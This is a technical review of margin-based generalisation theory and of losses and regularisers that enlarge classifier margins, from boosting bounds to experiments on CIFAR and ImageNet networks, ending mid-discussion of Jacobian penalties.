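Arc-gv's smallest margin was larger than AdaBoost's on three of the five datasets, but AdaBoost's average margin was two to four times as large as arc-gv's on all five. AdaBoost also had lower test error on four of them, which agrees with the theory if the whole distribution of margins matters and not just the smallest one. But even a fourfold difference in average margin changed test error by less than half a percentage point.

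Reyzin and Schapire found no base classifier of fixed complexity that gave arc-gv larger margins overall. The same problem could arise in a neural network, whose last layer takes a weighted vote over features the earlier layers have learned. A regulariser designed to increase margins might do so by making those features more complicated. Dividing by the spectral complexity is meant to correct for this, but that quantity measures complexity only through the size of the weights.

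### Why the smallest margin matters less than the rest

Later theory supports the emphasis on the whole distribution. Gao and Zhou (2010), in *On the Doubt about Margin Explanation of Boosting*, proved a limit that uses the same quantities as the one from 1998 but is sharper than Breiman's. Apart from constants, it is

s + √(sk) + k

where s is the share of training examples with margins below γ. If every margin is at least γ, then s is zero and only Breiman's k remains.

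Suppose there are 100,000 training examples and a million possible base classifiers, and that 1% of the examples have margins between 0.1 and 0.5 while the rest have larger ones. If γ is set to the smallest margin, 0.1, k is 15.9%. If γ is 0.5, k falls to 0.64% and the limit is 1% + 0.8% + 0.64%, or about 2.4%. Setting γ above the margins of the lowest 1% of examples therefore gives a much lower limit. A regulariser that raised the smallest margin from 0.1 to 0.2 by lowering the margins of the other 99% could easily raise the limit.

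Researchers have since worked out how far this theory can go. Larsen and Schalburg (2025), in *Tight Margin-Based Generalization Bounds for Voting Classifiers over Finite Hypothesis Sets*, improved the limit until it matched a known lower bound, apart from constants, when the number of base classifiers is finite. Høgsgaard (2026), in *Tight Generalization Bound for AdaBoost*, did the same for AdaBoost itself with base classifiers from possibly infinite sets. If each base classifier beats guessing by an advantage g, so that it is wrong on at most ½ − g of the weight, the worst-case test error is, apart from constants,

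d ln(ng²/d)/(ng²) + ln(1/δ)/n

where d measures the richness of the base classifiers and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. The proof combines a new margin theorem with an older result that AdaBoost gives every training example a margin of more than g/2 after ln(n)/g² rounds. With 1,000 examples and an advantage of 0.1, this takes 691 rounds and the guaranteed margin is 0.05.

The margin argument therefore gives the right worst-case rate for boosting, but nobody has shown that it does so for deep networks. A particular dataset need not resemble the worst case. Low error also doesn't depend on large margins alone, since other ways of combining weak classifiers avoid the logarithm in AdaBoost's rate. For example, *Improved Margin Generalization Bounds for Voting Classifiers* (2025) derives an optimal method that takes the majority vote of three large-margin classifiers.

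Experiments on boosting are consistent with the theory. Grove and Schuurmans used linear programming to reweight AdaBoost's votes to maximise the minimum margin. According to *Analysis of boosting algorithms using the smooth margin function* (2008), AdaBoost had smaller minimum margins than their method but larger margins overall, and often lower test error. The 2008 paper also describes an experiment with margins fixed in advance, in which the probability of a test error fell sharply as the margin rose. Wang, Sugiyama and colleagues compared AdaBoost with the linear-programming method by the "equilibrium margin", the threshold at which their upper bound on test error is lowest. AdaBoost usually had the larger equilibrium margin and the lower test error.

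These findings led to new algorithms. *MDBoost*, from *Boosting through Optimization of Margin Distributions* (2009), maximises the average margin and reduces the variance of the margins. It targets the whole margin distribution and is the closest precedent in boosting for the regulariser that Bartlett and colleagues wanted.

### A recipe for choosing a network's margins

Setting the margins of a neural network is harder, because its logit margins grow with its weights and ordinary optimisers control neither. *Investigating Generalization by Controlling Normalized Margin* (Farhang, Bernstein and colleagues, 2022) solved this for ReLU networks without bias terms. The normalised margin here is the logit margin divided by the product of the layers' ordinary norms and the length of the image vector, up to constants that depend on the layer and image sizes.

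1. They rescale every image to the same length. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, and they give it a length of √784 = 28.
2. They replace cross-entropy with a squared loss. For a target margin γ, the loss is zero only if the correct class's logit is γ and all the others are zero.
3. After every training step, they rescale each layer's weights to a fixed norm. They use Nero, an optimiser that keeps the incoming weights of every unit at length 1 and makes them add up to zero.

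Step 1 fixes the length of the images and step 3 fixes the norms, so the divisor is always 1. If training reaches zero loss, the normalised margin of every training image is exactly γ. The researchers can also choose a different margin for each image. In contrast, Jiang and colleagues warned that a penalty added to the loss might not change the margins.

The recipe only loosely controls the spectrally normalised margins of Bartlett and colleagues. For a layer connecting 5,000 units to 5,000 others, fixing the Frobenius norm at √5,000, or about 71, allows any spectral norm from 1 to 71. Even this loose control reversed one of the main findings of 2017.

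### Random labels with larger margins than true ones

Bartlett and colleagues found larger normalised margins in networks trained on true labels than in networks trained on random ones. Farhang and colleagues first reproduced this with five-layer networks of 5,000 units per layer, trained on 1,000 MNIST images. They set the target margin to 1 for the true labels and 10 for the random labels, and did not constrain the weights. The network trained on random labels had larger raw margins, but the network trained on true labels had larger margins after division by the spectral complexity, as the theory suggests. The network trained on true labels classified more than 80% of the test images correctly, and the other classified 8.3% correctly.

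They then fixed the weight norms and raised the target for the random labels to 100. The network trained on random labels now had larger spectrally normalised margins than the one trained on true labels with a target of 1, but its test accuracy was 10%, which is chance, compared with 81% for the other network.

This is consistent with the theorem, but the theorem guarantees little here. Except for unlucky samples, the theorem's limit on test error must be at least 90% for the network trained on random labels, because that is the network's true test error. The limit depends on the labels only through the margins, and the network trained on true labels had smaller margins, so its limit is even higher, although its actual test error was 19%.

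Comparing networks trained on true labels with networks trained on random labels changes the task as well as the margins. Farhang and colleagues also compared "twin" networks that learned the same 500 correctly labelled MNIST images with the same target margin. Both were two-layer networks with 2,048 hidden units. One twin was also trained to fit 1,000 additional images with random labels at that margin. The two margin distributions on the 500 shared images were nearly the same, but test accuracy was 81% for the twin trained only on those images and 35% for the other.

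The experiment uses an unrealistic two wrong labels for every right one, but it shows that many different functions fit the same 500 images with the same margins and weight norms, and that some of them are poor classifiers. So even with a regulariser that fixes the margins, the optimiser, the architecture and the rest of the data still determine which of these functions is learned.

A second twin experiment tested the role of the optimiser without any wrong labels. To produce one twin, the researchers repeatedly drew random weights for a seven-layer network until it correctly classified five MNIST images as 0 or 1. They then trained the other twin by gradient descent to copy its outputs on those five images, which made the margins equal to within 0.004%. Averaged over 1,000 pairs at each of several widths, test accuracy differed clearly between the two methods at some widths. The researchers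 saw similar differences with other pairs of digits, and with convolutional networks that distinguished dogs from ships in CIFAR-10. Five images make a very small training set, so the size of the effect may not carry over to ordinary training, but the optimiser evidently affects test accuracy in a way that the margin does not measure.

### Larger margins in ordinary training

Larger margins did help in a more usual setting, with correct labels and only one thing varied at a time. Farhang and colleagues trained two-layer networks on 1,000 MNIST images in ten classes and changed the margin in three ways. They varied the size of the starting weights with a target margin of 1, varied the target margin with a fixed starting size and unconstrained weights, and used the full recipe to set the normalised margin directly.

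In all three experiments, test accuracy rose with the normalised margin, which is the target margin divided by the product of the layers' norms. The three curves of accuracy against normalised margin nearly coincided. The starting size of the weights can change a network's accuracy from good to chance level, and here its effect seemed to come largely through the normalised margin. These experiments are the strongest evidence that raising margins can lower test error in a neural network, because the researchers set the margins rather than only observing them.

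They explain the effect with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions whose values at any set of inputs have a joint normal distribution. An infinitely wide network with random weights behaves like one. Suppose we draw such networks at random, with L layers and weights of scale σ in each, and keep only those that output exactly γ on every training image of one class and −γ on every image of the other. Multiply the output on a new image by its correct label, +1 or −1, so that a positive number is a right answer. This number has a normal distribution with

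mean γC₁ and standard deviation σ^L √C₂

C₁ and C₂ depend on the images, the labels and the number of layers, but not on γ or σ. The mean is the signal that the training data provide about the new image, and the rest is noise from the random weights. The ratio γ/σ^L acts as the normalised margin, and increasing it raises the signal relative to the noise.

Averaging the outputs of m networks divides the standard deviation by √m, so the model predicts that 100 networks together do as well as one network with ten times the margin. In the table, σ = 1 and C₂ = 1. The last two columns list the probability of a right answer for an image when the signal is correct (C₁ = 0.5) and when it is wrong (C₁ = −0.5).

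| Target margin γ | Networks averaged | Right if the signal is correct | Right if the signal is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 54% | 46% |
| 2 | 1 | 84% | 16% |
| 10 | 1 | over 99.99% | under 0.01% |
| 0.2 | 100 | 84% | 16% |

Farhang and colleagues tested this prediction on five-layer networks with 2,048 units per layer, trained to tell even digits from odd ones on 1,000 MNIST images. They set target margins between 0.001 and 10 and averaged the outputs of networks with the same margin. Test accuracy rose with both the margin and the number of networks averaged, and an average of small-margin networks was as accurate as a single large-margin network. Draws from the Gaussian process gave very similar curves.

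A larger margin removes noise but cannot correct an image for which the signal is wrong, so accuracy levels off as margins grow. If large image classifiers behave like this, a regulariser that raises margins will help when margins are small and do almost nothing once the noise is gone. This could be one reason some networks gain little from regularisation, but the experiments did not test it on any network of practical size.

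The Gaussian process model may also explain why the attack with random labels worked. A Gaussian process can produce functions that fit the training images with a large margin and perform badly on other images, but it rarely does. The 1,000 random labels forced the network to become one of these rare functions. The model explains the five-image twins less well, because it describes randomly drawn networks, and networks trained by gradient descent did not always match the accuracy of randomly drawn ones.

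Large margins may also make uncertainty harder to detect. Some systems train several networks and treat disagreement among them as a sign of uncertainty. Under the model, networks with large normalised margins all converge on nearly the same function, so they would agree even where they are wrong. Farhang and colleagues therefore suggest training the members of such ensembles to small margins.

### Breiman's dilemma in larger image networks

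The networks in these experiments learned from at most 1,500 images. In *Rethinking Breiman's Dilemma in Neural Networks*, Zhu, Huang and Yao (2018) studied larger networks, but they tracked margins during training and did not set them. They trained networks with five convolutional layers on CIFAR-10 after randomly permuting 10% of the labels, and normalised the margins by an estimate of the product of the layers' spectral norms. The estimate included the rescaling by batch normalisation, so that growth in scale-invariant weights did not distort it.

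In a network with 50 channels per layer (92,610 weights), test error started to rise after about 10 epochs while training error kept falling to zero. The small margins grew throughout training. The large ones grew until about epoch 10 and then shrank, because fitting the hard images required lower confidence on the easy ones. The point when the large margins began to shrink was therefore a good time to stop training, and finding it required no held-out images.

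With 400 channels, or 5.8 million weights, this signal disappeared. Test error again rose after an early minimum, but all the training margins kept growing. In a ResNet-18 trained on the same noisy labels, test error had two low points. The second had higher test error than the first, even though the training margins were larger across the distribution. Breiman found the same pattern of larger margins and higher test error with arc-gv, but here it appeared within a single training run of a standard image network.

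The size of the network relative to the difficulty of the data seems to determine which pattern appears. The 400-channel network could raise all its margins at once on CIFAR-10 but not on CIFAR-100. ResNet-18, with 11 million weights, could do so on CIFAR-100 but not on Mini-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. With a tighter estimate of the spectral norms, margins predicted test error for a wider range of networks, but still not for large enough ones.

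The wrong labels probably account for much of this. A network can give a mislabelled image a positive margin only by memorising it, so on noisy data the smallest margins tend to belong to the images it would do best to ignore. A regulariser that pushes up the smallest margins would have its strongest effect on those images. One that raises the average margin, or leaves out a small share of the training set, would be less affected by this problem, and the theory of voting classifiers also supports this kind of target.

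Zhu and colleagues could not tell whether the growing margins harmed the larger networks, since memorising the wrong labels could have raised both the margins and the test error. Testing this would require setting the margins of a network like ResNet-18 on a full dataset, with clean and with noisy labels, while leaving the rest of the training unchanged. Farhang and colleagues' method does not transfer directly, because it relies on networks without added constants and on training to almost zero squared loss, which took up to 250,000 epochs on 1,000 digits. On full-size image datasets, changing the loss function is a more practical way to encourage larger margins.

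## Trials of losses that enlarge the gap between class scores

The most direct way to build larger margins into training is to charge the network for every training image whose logit margin is below a target Δ. Khazem (2026), in *Margin and Consistency Supervision for Calibrated and Robust Vision Models*, adds such a charge to the cross-entropy loss:

max(0, Δ − logit margin)²

If Δ is 3, an image with a margin of 2 adds 1 to the loss and an image with a margin of 4 adds nothing. Another common design subtracts a fixed amount m from the correct class's logit during training, so that class needs a larger lead before the loss becomes small. If the logits are 5, 3 and 1, with the correct class first, setting m = 2 changes them to 3, 3 and 1 and raises the loss from 0.14 to 0.76.

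### How larger weights satisfy a required gap

Training can lower both losses without improving the classifier. Multiplying the last layer's weights by 3 turns the logits into 15, 9 and 3. The margin rises from 2 to 6, well past the target, and the loss with m = 2 falls from 0.76 to 0.018. The predictions and the normalised margin stay the same, as in the earlier examples of rescaling.

A fixed m also loses its influence as training goes on. Once margins are large, an image's cross-entropy loss is roughly the sum of e^(−gap) over the wrong classes, and subtracting m from each gap multiplies this sum by e^m. Because this factor is the same for every image, it doesn't change the direction of the gradient, so m acts like a higher learning rate.

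In *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026; not the group that studied Breiman's dilemma) divided all the logits by a constant before computing the loss, so that the network needed proportionally larger gaps to reach the same loss. A ResNet-32 scored 70.6% on CIFAR-100 with the best constant and 70.9% without the division. A network can cancel the constant by scaling up its logits by the same factor.

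*MCEL* (2026), a loss for low-precision networks that must tolerate errors, squeezes the logits into a fixed range before subtracting the margin. This limits the gain from scaling up the weights, but the weights can still grow until the logits reach the ends of the range.

### Fixing the lengths of weights and features

Other losses measure the gap as an angle. The inputs to the last layer are called features, and each class has its own weight vector in that layer. Without added constants, the logit of class j is

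(length of the weight vector) × (length of the feature vector) × cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two vectors. Scaling up the network changes the lengths but not the angles.

Liu, Wen and colleagues (2016), in *Large-Margin Softmax Loss for Convolutional Neural Networks*, multiply the angle between an image's feature vector and the correct class's weight vector by a whole number m during training. Suppose m = 2, all weight vectors have the same length and the weight vectors of two classes are 90 degrees apart. With the ordinary loss, the correct class scores higher for any image within 45 degrees of its weight vector. With the new loss, it scores higher only within 30 degrees, which leaves an empty band of 30 degrees between the classes.

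This loss does not fix the lengths. Scaling cannot satisfy an angular requirement that an image fails, but once an image passes, longer vectors lower its loss and weaken the pressure to improve the angle further. A successor called A-Softmax fixed the lengths of the weight vectors. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *CosFace*, fixed the lengths of both, setting every weight vector to length 1 and every feature vector to length s. During training the correct class's logit is

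s × (cos θ − m)

and the other logits are s × cos θ for their own angles. For example, let s = 10 and m = 0.35, and suppose the cosines are 0.8 for the correct class and 0.6 for one other class. The logits in the loss are 4.5 and 6, so the loss is 1.70, compared with 0.13 without the margin. Training cannot lengthen the vectors, so it has to turn them until the cosines differ by more than 0.35.

Wang and colleagues give two reasons for fixing the feature lengths. When the lengths are free, training makes the features of easy images much longer than those of hard ones, which lowers the loss without improving the angles of the hard images. Early in training, while most images still fail the margin requirement, training can also lower the loss just by shortening the features.

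The fixed length s must be large enough for the loss to become small. With C classes, reaching a probability P for the correct class requires an s of at least

((C − 1)/C) × ln((C − 1)P/(1 − P))

For P = 0.99 this is 6.1 with 10 classes and 11.5 with 1,000.

*ArcFace* (Deng, 2018) adds the margin to the angle between an image's features and its class's weight vector. With a margin of 20 degrees, the loss treats an angle of 30 degrees as 50 degrees. According to the survey *Loss Functions and Metrics in Deep Learning* (2023), ArcFace also normalises the features and the weights of the correct class, then multiplies by a scale factor.

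CosFace and ArcFace were designed for face recognition, where the system compares two photographs by the angle between their feature vectors. The people photographed may not appear in the training set, so each person's features need to form a tight cluster far from everyone else's. An ordinary image classifier only has to put a new image on the right side of the boundaries between the classes it was trained on. CosFace's results on three face benchmarks and ArcFace's on more than ten are therefore weak evidence about test error on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. The survey *Recent Advances in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2015) reports that large-margin softmax, which had a broader purpose, beat the ordinary loss on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

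Fixing the lengths in the last layer also does not constrain the earlier layers, which can separate the training classes by reacting more sharply to small differences between images. This raises the network's complexity. In a ReLU network without bias terms, once the feature length is fixed, rescaling the earlier weights does not change the predictions, so those weights can grow and lower the normalised margin.

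### Trials on CIFAR and ImageNet

*Improving Generalization of Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Margin Distribution* (Lyu, Wang and Zhou, 2018) takes up the idea from boosting that the whole distribution of margins matters. Its loss is zero for margins inside a chosen band and grows with the square of the distance outside it, so it discourages very large margins as well as small ones. The loss is meant to lower the ratio of the margins' standard deviation to their mean, which does not change when all the margins are rescaled.

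The table lists their test accuracies for AlexNet on CIFAR-10, in per cent.

| Other regularisers | Cross-entropy | Margin-distribution loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.2 | 76.8 |
| Dropout | 83.5 | 84.6 |
| Batch normalisation | 81.5 | 86.2 |
| Both | 85.8 | 87.6 |

With only 5% of the training images and no other regulariser, accuracy rose from 36.3% to 47.1%. However, Lyu and colleagues tuned the band on held-out images but left the learning rate and momentum at common defaults, and they removed weight decay from every network. A better-tuned cross-entropy run might have reduced the difference.

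In *PENEX*, Kladny, Schölkopf and Muehlebach (2025) retested the same loss on CIFAR-10 and found almost no gain in accuracy, with 78.6% against 78.5% for cross-entropy. Their small convolutional network used dropout but no batch normalisation. The corresponding gain in the 2018 table is 1.1 points, the smallest of the four there.

PENEX itself adapts the exponential loss behind AdaBoost. For an image with logits f₁, f₂ and so on, of which f_y belongs to the correct class, the loss is

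e^(−αf_y) + ρ(e^f₁ + e^f₂ + …)

The first part of the loss falls as the correct logit rises, and the second stops the logits from rising without limit. The constant α is tuned, while a formula updates ρ during training. A badly misclassified image has much more influence than under cross-entropy, whose gradient levels off as the correct logit falls.

Kladny and colleagues compared PENEX with label smoothing, which takes a small part of the correct class's target probability and shares it equally among all classes. Label smoothing also sets a target for the gap between logits. With 10 classes and a smoothing of 0.1, the target probabilities are 0.91 for the correct class and 0.01 for each of the others. The loss is lowest when the correct logit leads every other by ln 91, or about 4.5, and rises if the lead grows further. The table lists test accuracy in per cent.

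| Network and dataset | Cross-entropy | Label smoothing | PENEX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 78.5 | 78.9 | 79.3 |
| Small convolutional, CIFAR-10 with 10% wrong labels | 72.4 | 74.7 | 76.6 |
| Small convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 44.3 | 45.1 | 46.0 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 94.7 | 94.9 | 94.8 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 57.1 | 57.1 | 60.1 |
| ViT-Base, ImageNet | 64.8 | 65.1 | 59.0 |

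On the small network with clean labels, PENEX gained 0.8 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.7 on CIFAR-100, and label smoothing gained about half as much on each. These gains are hard to distinguish from chance because the standard deviations, about 0.4 points, come from resampling the test images rather than from retraining with other random seeds. In a separate comparison, the standard version of PENEX scored 78.6% on CIFAR-10, barely above cross-entropy.

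The baselines are also weak. The small network has three convolutional layers and was trained without augmentation or batch normalisation. The 3-point gain with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 was over a cross-entropy baseline of only 57.1% accuracy. The ResNet-32 of Zhu and colleagues, which has far fewer weights, reached 70.9% on the same dataset with cross-entropy. On CIFAR-10, where the ResNet-18 baseline was strong, PENEX gained 0.1 points and label smoothing 0.2.

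On ImageNet, PENEX raised test error from 35.2% to 41.0%, which Kladny and colleagues describe as slightly worse. Training was unstable, so they lowered the learning rate to a hundredth of that used for the other losses. They also did not tune α. The lower learning rate may account for much of the increase in error, but requiring it is a drawback of PENEX.

PENEX gained 4.2 points with 10% wrong labels and 3.6 with 40%, more than label smoothing each time. With labels containing real mistakes by human annotators, PENEX and label smoothing both reached 71.7%, against 69.7% for cross-entropy. These results are surprising because a loss that concentrates on misclassified images should push the network to memorise mislabelled ones, and Zhu, Huang and Yao found that larger margins went with higher test error when they trained on noisy labels. Kladny and colleagues suggest a link to deep networks'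 ability to fit random labels, but they do not test it.

Khazem's method, MaCS, combines the penalty described at the start of this section with a consistency term, which penalises differences between the network's predictions for an image and for a slightly noisy and blurred copy of it. His ablation on CIFAR-100 used ConvNeXt-Tiny.

| Loss | Test accuracy (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 75.53 | |
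| With the margin term | 75.89 | +0.36 |
| With the consistency term | 76.21 | +0.68 |
| With both | 77.65 | +2.12 |

The margin term alone removed only about 1.5% of the errors, and its low target helps to explain why. Khazem sets Δ to 1, and with two classes a margin of 1 corresponds to a probability of only 0.73 for the correct class. Cross-entropy keeps pushing the margins of training images well beyond 1, so the penalty is probably zero for most of them by the end of training. The ablation does not explain why the two terms together gained twice the sum of their separate gains.

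With ResNet-50, Khazem also compared MaCS with mixup, which trains on weighted averages of two images and of their labels.

| Dataset | Cross-entropy | Label smoothing | Mixup | MaCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 87.63 | 88.85 | 89.63 | 91.10 |
| CIFAR-100 | 63.41 | 65.38 | 66.34 | 69.23 |

MaCS had the highest accuracy here and in 27 of 38 combinations of dataset and network, but it takes about twice as long to train as cross-entropy because it processes a second copy of each image. Label smoothing and mixup add almost no training time. The baseline is again weak. Although these networks were pretrained on ImageNet, the ResNet-50 had a test error of 12.4% on CIFAR-10, more than twice the 5.3% of the ResNet-18 that Kladny and colleagues trained with cross-entropy. Most of the improvement might disappear with a better training recipe.

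Khazem, the paper's only author, ran no ImageNet experiments and lists them as future work. One table reports that MaCS raised ResNet-50's average margin on CIFAR-100 test images from 2.31 to 3.64, and another gives the same two figures for ConvNeXt-Tiny. Two networks whose accuracies with cross-entropy differ by 12 points are very unlikely to have margins that agree to two decimal places both with and without MaCS, so at least one of the tables is probably wrong. The text also mentions a slight loss of accuracy in the ablation, although the table lists a gain.

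### Larger margins for harder classes

A single rescaling of the weights cannot cancel margins that differ from class to class. LDAM, a loss from 2019, uses such margins for datasets where some classes have far fewer training images than others. Its margin is proportional to the class's share of the training images raised to the power −1/4, so a class that is 16 times rarer gets twice the margin. On a balanced dataset such as CIFAR-100, all the margins are equal, so the loss requires one fixed gap. LDAM gained 0.2 points on both CIFAR-100 and ImageNet when Zhu and colleagues tested it on balanced data.

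Their own method, MR², sets each class's margin according to how hard the class is. In the networks they studied, the features of classes with low accuracy varied more from image to image. MR² divides the logits of each training image by a number γ, which is proportional to the cube root of the average squared feature length of the image's class. A class whose average is eight times another's has twice the γ, so its images need twice the logit gap to reach the same loss. A second term pulls together the features of images from the same class when they are too far apart.

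Zhu and colleagues sorted the ImageNet classes by accuracy into three equal groups and averaged three runs. The table lists overall test accuracy in per cent and the gains in percentage points. MoCo v2, CLIP and MAE are methods for pretraining a network without class labels.

| Network | Cross-entropy | MR² | Gain, easy classes | Gain, medium classes | Gain, hard classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
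| ResNet-50, from scratch | 71.7 | 74.2 | +1.4 | +2.8 | +3.3 |
| ResNet-50, MoCo v2 (logit part only) | 71.1 | 72.4 | +0.6 | +1.3 | +2.0 |
| ResNet-50, CLIP | 75.2 | 76.9 | +0.4 | +1.4 | +3.2 |
| ViT-B/32, CLIP | 75.6 | 77.1 | +0.3 | +1.5 | +2.8 |
| ViT-B/16, MAE | 80.4 | 82.0 | +0.3 | +1.4 | +3.4 |

Of the losses in this section, MR² has the best results on ImageNet. It helped all three groups of classes in every network, whereas Balestriero and colleagues found that weight decay helps some classes and not others. The overall gains of 1.3 to 2.5 points are several times the reported standard deviations of 0.1 to 0.3 points. MR² also helped under stronger augmentation, which often makes weight decay and dropout redundant. With AutoAugment, it raised the CLIP ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.2% to 78.1%.

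The logit margins account for about half of this gain. Used alone, they added 0.7 points with each CLIP network and 0.9 with the MAE network, out of total gains of 1.5 to 1.7 points. The baseline for training from scratch is also weak. Balestriero and colleagues reached 77.14% with a ResNet-50 and standard cropping, 3 points more than the ResNet-50 trained from scratch with MR².

On CIFAR-100, class-specific logit margins raised the ResNet-32's accuracy from 70.9% to 72.8%, while the uniform margin had no effect. The benefit therefore appears to come from varying the margin by class rather than from a larger gap overall. Ambiguous labels may keep some classes hard whatever their margin, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that MR² does not address wrong labels or classes that appear together.

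### Whether a larger gap tightens the bound

These papers justify their losses partly by upper bounds on test error that fall as margins grow. Khazem cites the 2017 theorem and argues that enforcing the gap reduces the share of training images with small margins, "tightening the generalization bound". The bound tightens only if the network's spectral complexity does not grow enough to cancel the gain.

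In the earlier three-layer example, the complexity term at a threshold of 1 is about 6,300. If the new loss cuts the share of training images below this threshold from 10% to 2%, the limit falls by 0.08, but a rise of little more than 0.001% in the spectral complexity would cancel this.

Kladny and colleagues prove an upper bound on the share of training images with margins of at most γ. With α = 1 and ρ = 0.01, the bound is 10 × e^(γ/2) times the average PENEX loss. But the penalty includes the correct class's logit, f, so each image's loss is at least e^(−f) + 0.01e^f. This is never less than 0.2, its value at f = ln 10, so the bound is at least 200%. The same calculation gives more than 100% for any positive α and ρ, so the theorem is true but gives no information about any network's margins. The bound on test error that they derive from it is uninformative for the same reason.

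The theorem behind MR² treats the features as fixed and covers only the choice of the last layer's weights. It guarantees nothing for ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and 1.28 million images. Its complexity term falls below 100% only when γ is so large that the logits divided by γ are nearly equal for all classes, and the other term is then above 900%. The formula for γ may still be a sensible way to distribute margins among classes, but the evidence for it is the accuracy it achieves.

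None of these three studies reports the spectral complexity of its networks, so their results do not show whether the losses raised normalised margins. Zhu and colleagues avoid comparing raw logit margins because logit sizes differ between networks. They report that MR² widened the smallest angle between two classes' weight vectors from 58.4 to 81.8 degrees. Rescaling the weight vectors cannot change this angle, but the angle describes only the last layer.

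Khazem comes closest to testing whether the margins grew relative to the network's sensitivity. He reports that the average margin rose by 58% while the length of the logit vector rose by only about 5%, which suggests that the larger margins did not come from larger logits. When he added small random noise to the test images, the logits changed 28% less per unit of noise than with cross-entropy. If these figures are right, the margins did grow relative to sensitivity around real images. However, the repeated margin figures cast doubt on this calculation, which also doesn't separate the effects of the loss's two terms. The fall in sensitivity could come entirely from the consistency term, which trains the network to ignore noise.

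## Trials of regularisers that limit sensitivity or enlarge margins at every layer

A regulariser can raise a normalised margin by widening the gap between logits or by lowering the divisor. The divisor that Bartlett and colleagues use includes spectral norms, which several researchers have penalised. Others have penalised the network's actual sensitivity around the training images, or have tried to push the class boundary further from both the image and the activations inside the network.

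### Penalties on spectral norms

Ludwig (2016), in *Deep Learning with Eigenvalue Decay Regularizer*, adds to the loss the term

C₁s₁ + C₂s₂ + …

where s₁ is the spectral norm of the first layer's weight matrix W and C₁ sets the strength of the penalty for that layer. He estimates s by multiplying a vector of ones by WWᵀ nine times, which turns the vector towards the direction that the matrix stretches most. The calculation lengthened an epoch on CIFAR-10 from 39 to 67 seconds.

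Ludwig added the penalty to the two fully connected layers of a small convolutional network that already used dropout, and trained it without augmentation. Averaged over ten runs, test accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from a weak baseline of 77.95% to 80.66%, compared with 79.11% for an L2 penalty on the same layers. He chose the strength of his own penalty by cross-validation but reports no such tuning for the L2 penalty, so the comparison may favour his method.

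Ludwig also proved that an image's input margin is at least μ divided by the product of the layers' spectral norms. Shrinking the norms does not necessarily raise this bound, because μ depends on the same weights. In a ReLU network without bias terms, halving a hidden layer's weights halves both its spectral norm and μ, so the bound does not change. Ludwig acknowledges that the penalty does not ensure a larger margin by itself.

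Yoshida and Miyato (2017), in *Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning*, penalise the squares of the norms in every layer:

(λ/2)(s₁² + s₂² + … + s_L²)

For each layer, the penalty adds λs·uvᵀ to the gradient, where v is the unit vector that the layer's weight matrix stretches most, s is the factor by which it stretches v, and u is the direction of the resulting vector. The weights change little between steps, so one multiplication per step, starting from the previous v, keeps the estimate of v accurate enough.

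If a matrix has singular values 3, 1 and 1, weight decay shrinks all three in proportion, while the spectral penalty shrinks only the 3. The layer can then pass on more of its input for the same maximum stretch. Unlike proportional shrinking, the penalty can also lower the spectral complexity of Bartlett and colleagues relative to the margins. For three identical layers with spectral norm s and (2,1)-norm b, this complexity is about 5.2s²b, so cutting s by 10% while b hardly changes lowers it by about 19%.

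Yoshida and Miyato tested the penalty with small and large training batches. The table lists test accuracy in per cent. The STL-10 dataset has only 5,000 labelled training images.

| Network and dataset | Batch size | No regulariser | Weight decay | Spectral penalty | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 64 | 89.8 | 89.7 | 90.4 | 88.4 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 4,096 | 85.8 | 86.3 | 88.5 | 87.0 |
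| Network in network, CIFAR-100 | 64 | 62.6 | 67.2 | 66.9 | 62.7 |
| Network in network, CIFAR-100 | 4,096 | 59.7 | 61.8 | 64.0 | 60.7 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 64 | 67.5 | 71.8 | 70.9 | 67.5 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 4,096 | 63.9 | 67.1 | 69.7 | 64.9 |
| DenseNet, STL-10 | 64 | 72.4 | 72.3 | 73.5 | 70.7 |
| DenseNet, STL-10 | 4,096 | 68.6 | 68.9 | 69.7 | 67.6 |

The spectral penalty beat weight decay in six of the eight settings. The difference ranged from −0.9 to +1.2 points with small batches and from +0.8 to +2.6 with large ones. Yoshida and Miyato kept the strength of each penalty fixed but changed the learning rate with the batch size, and the best strength of weight decay depends on the learning rate. Retuning might therefore remove some of the spectral penalty's advantage with large batches. DenseNet uses batch normalisation, so part of the penalty's effect there probably comes from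 changing the effective learning rate, as with weight decay.

They chose spectral norms because these limit a network's sensitivity to changes in any image, including unseen ones. As the generalisation gap grew during training in their networks, the gradient of the loss with respect to test images also grew, while the gradient with respect to training images shrank.

### Penalties on the input-output Jacobian

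The price of covering every image is a very loose limit, because few real images meet the worst-case stretch in every layer. The input-output Jacobian J measures how fast each output changes with each pixel at one particular image. A penalty on its squared size, averaged over a batch of training images, is

(λ/2) × average of ‖J(x)‖²

where ‖J(x)‖² is the sum of all the squared derivatives. Rescaling scale-invariant weights leaves J unchanged, so a network with batch normalisation cannot escape this penalty as it escapes weight decay. Shrinking the last layer does reduce J, but it shrinks the logit margins too and raises the cross-entropy loss. To keep both terms low, the network needs large logit margins relative to its sensitivity.

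The exact calculation needs one backward pass through the network for every class. Sokolić, Giryes and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Large Margin Deep Neural Networks*, found that it made a training step on MNIST take ten times as long. For larger networks they used a faster version, which takes one randomly chosen output per image and penalises its gradient with respect to each layer's input. This version made a training step on ImageNet take 1.58 times as long.

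Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, estimate the whole Jacobian from a single pass. They draw a random unit vector v with one entry for each of the C classes, and use

‖J‖² = C × (average of ‖vJ‖² over all v)

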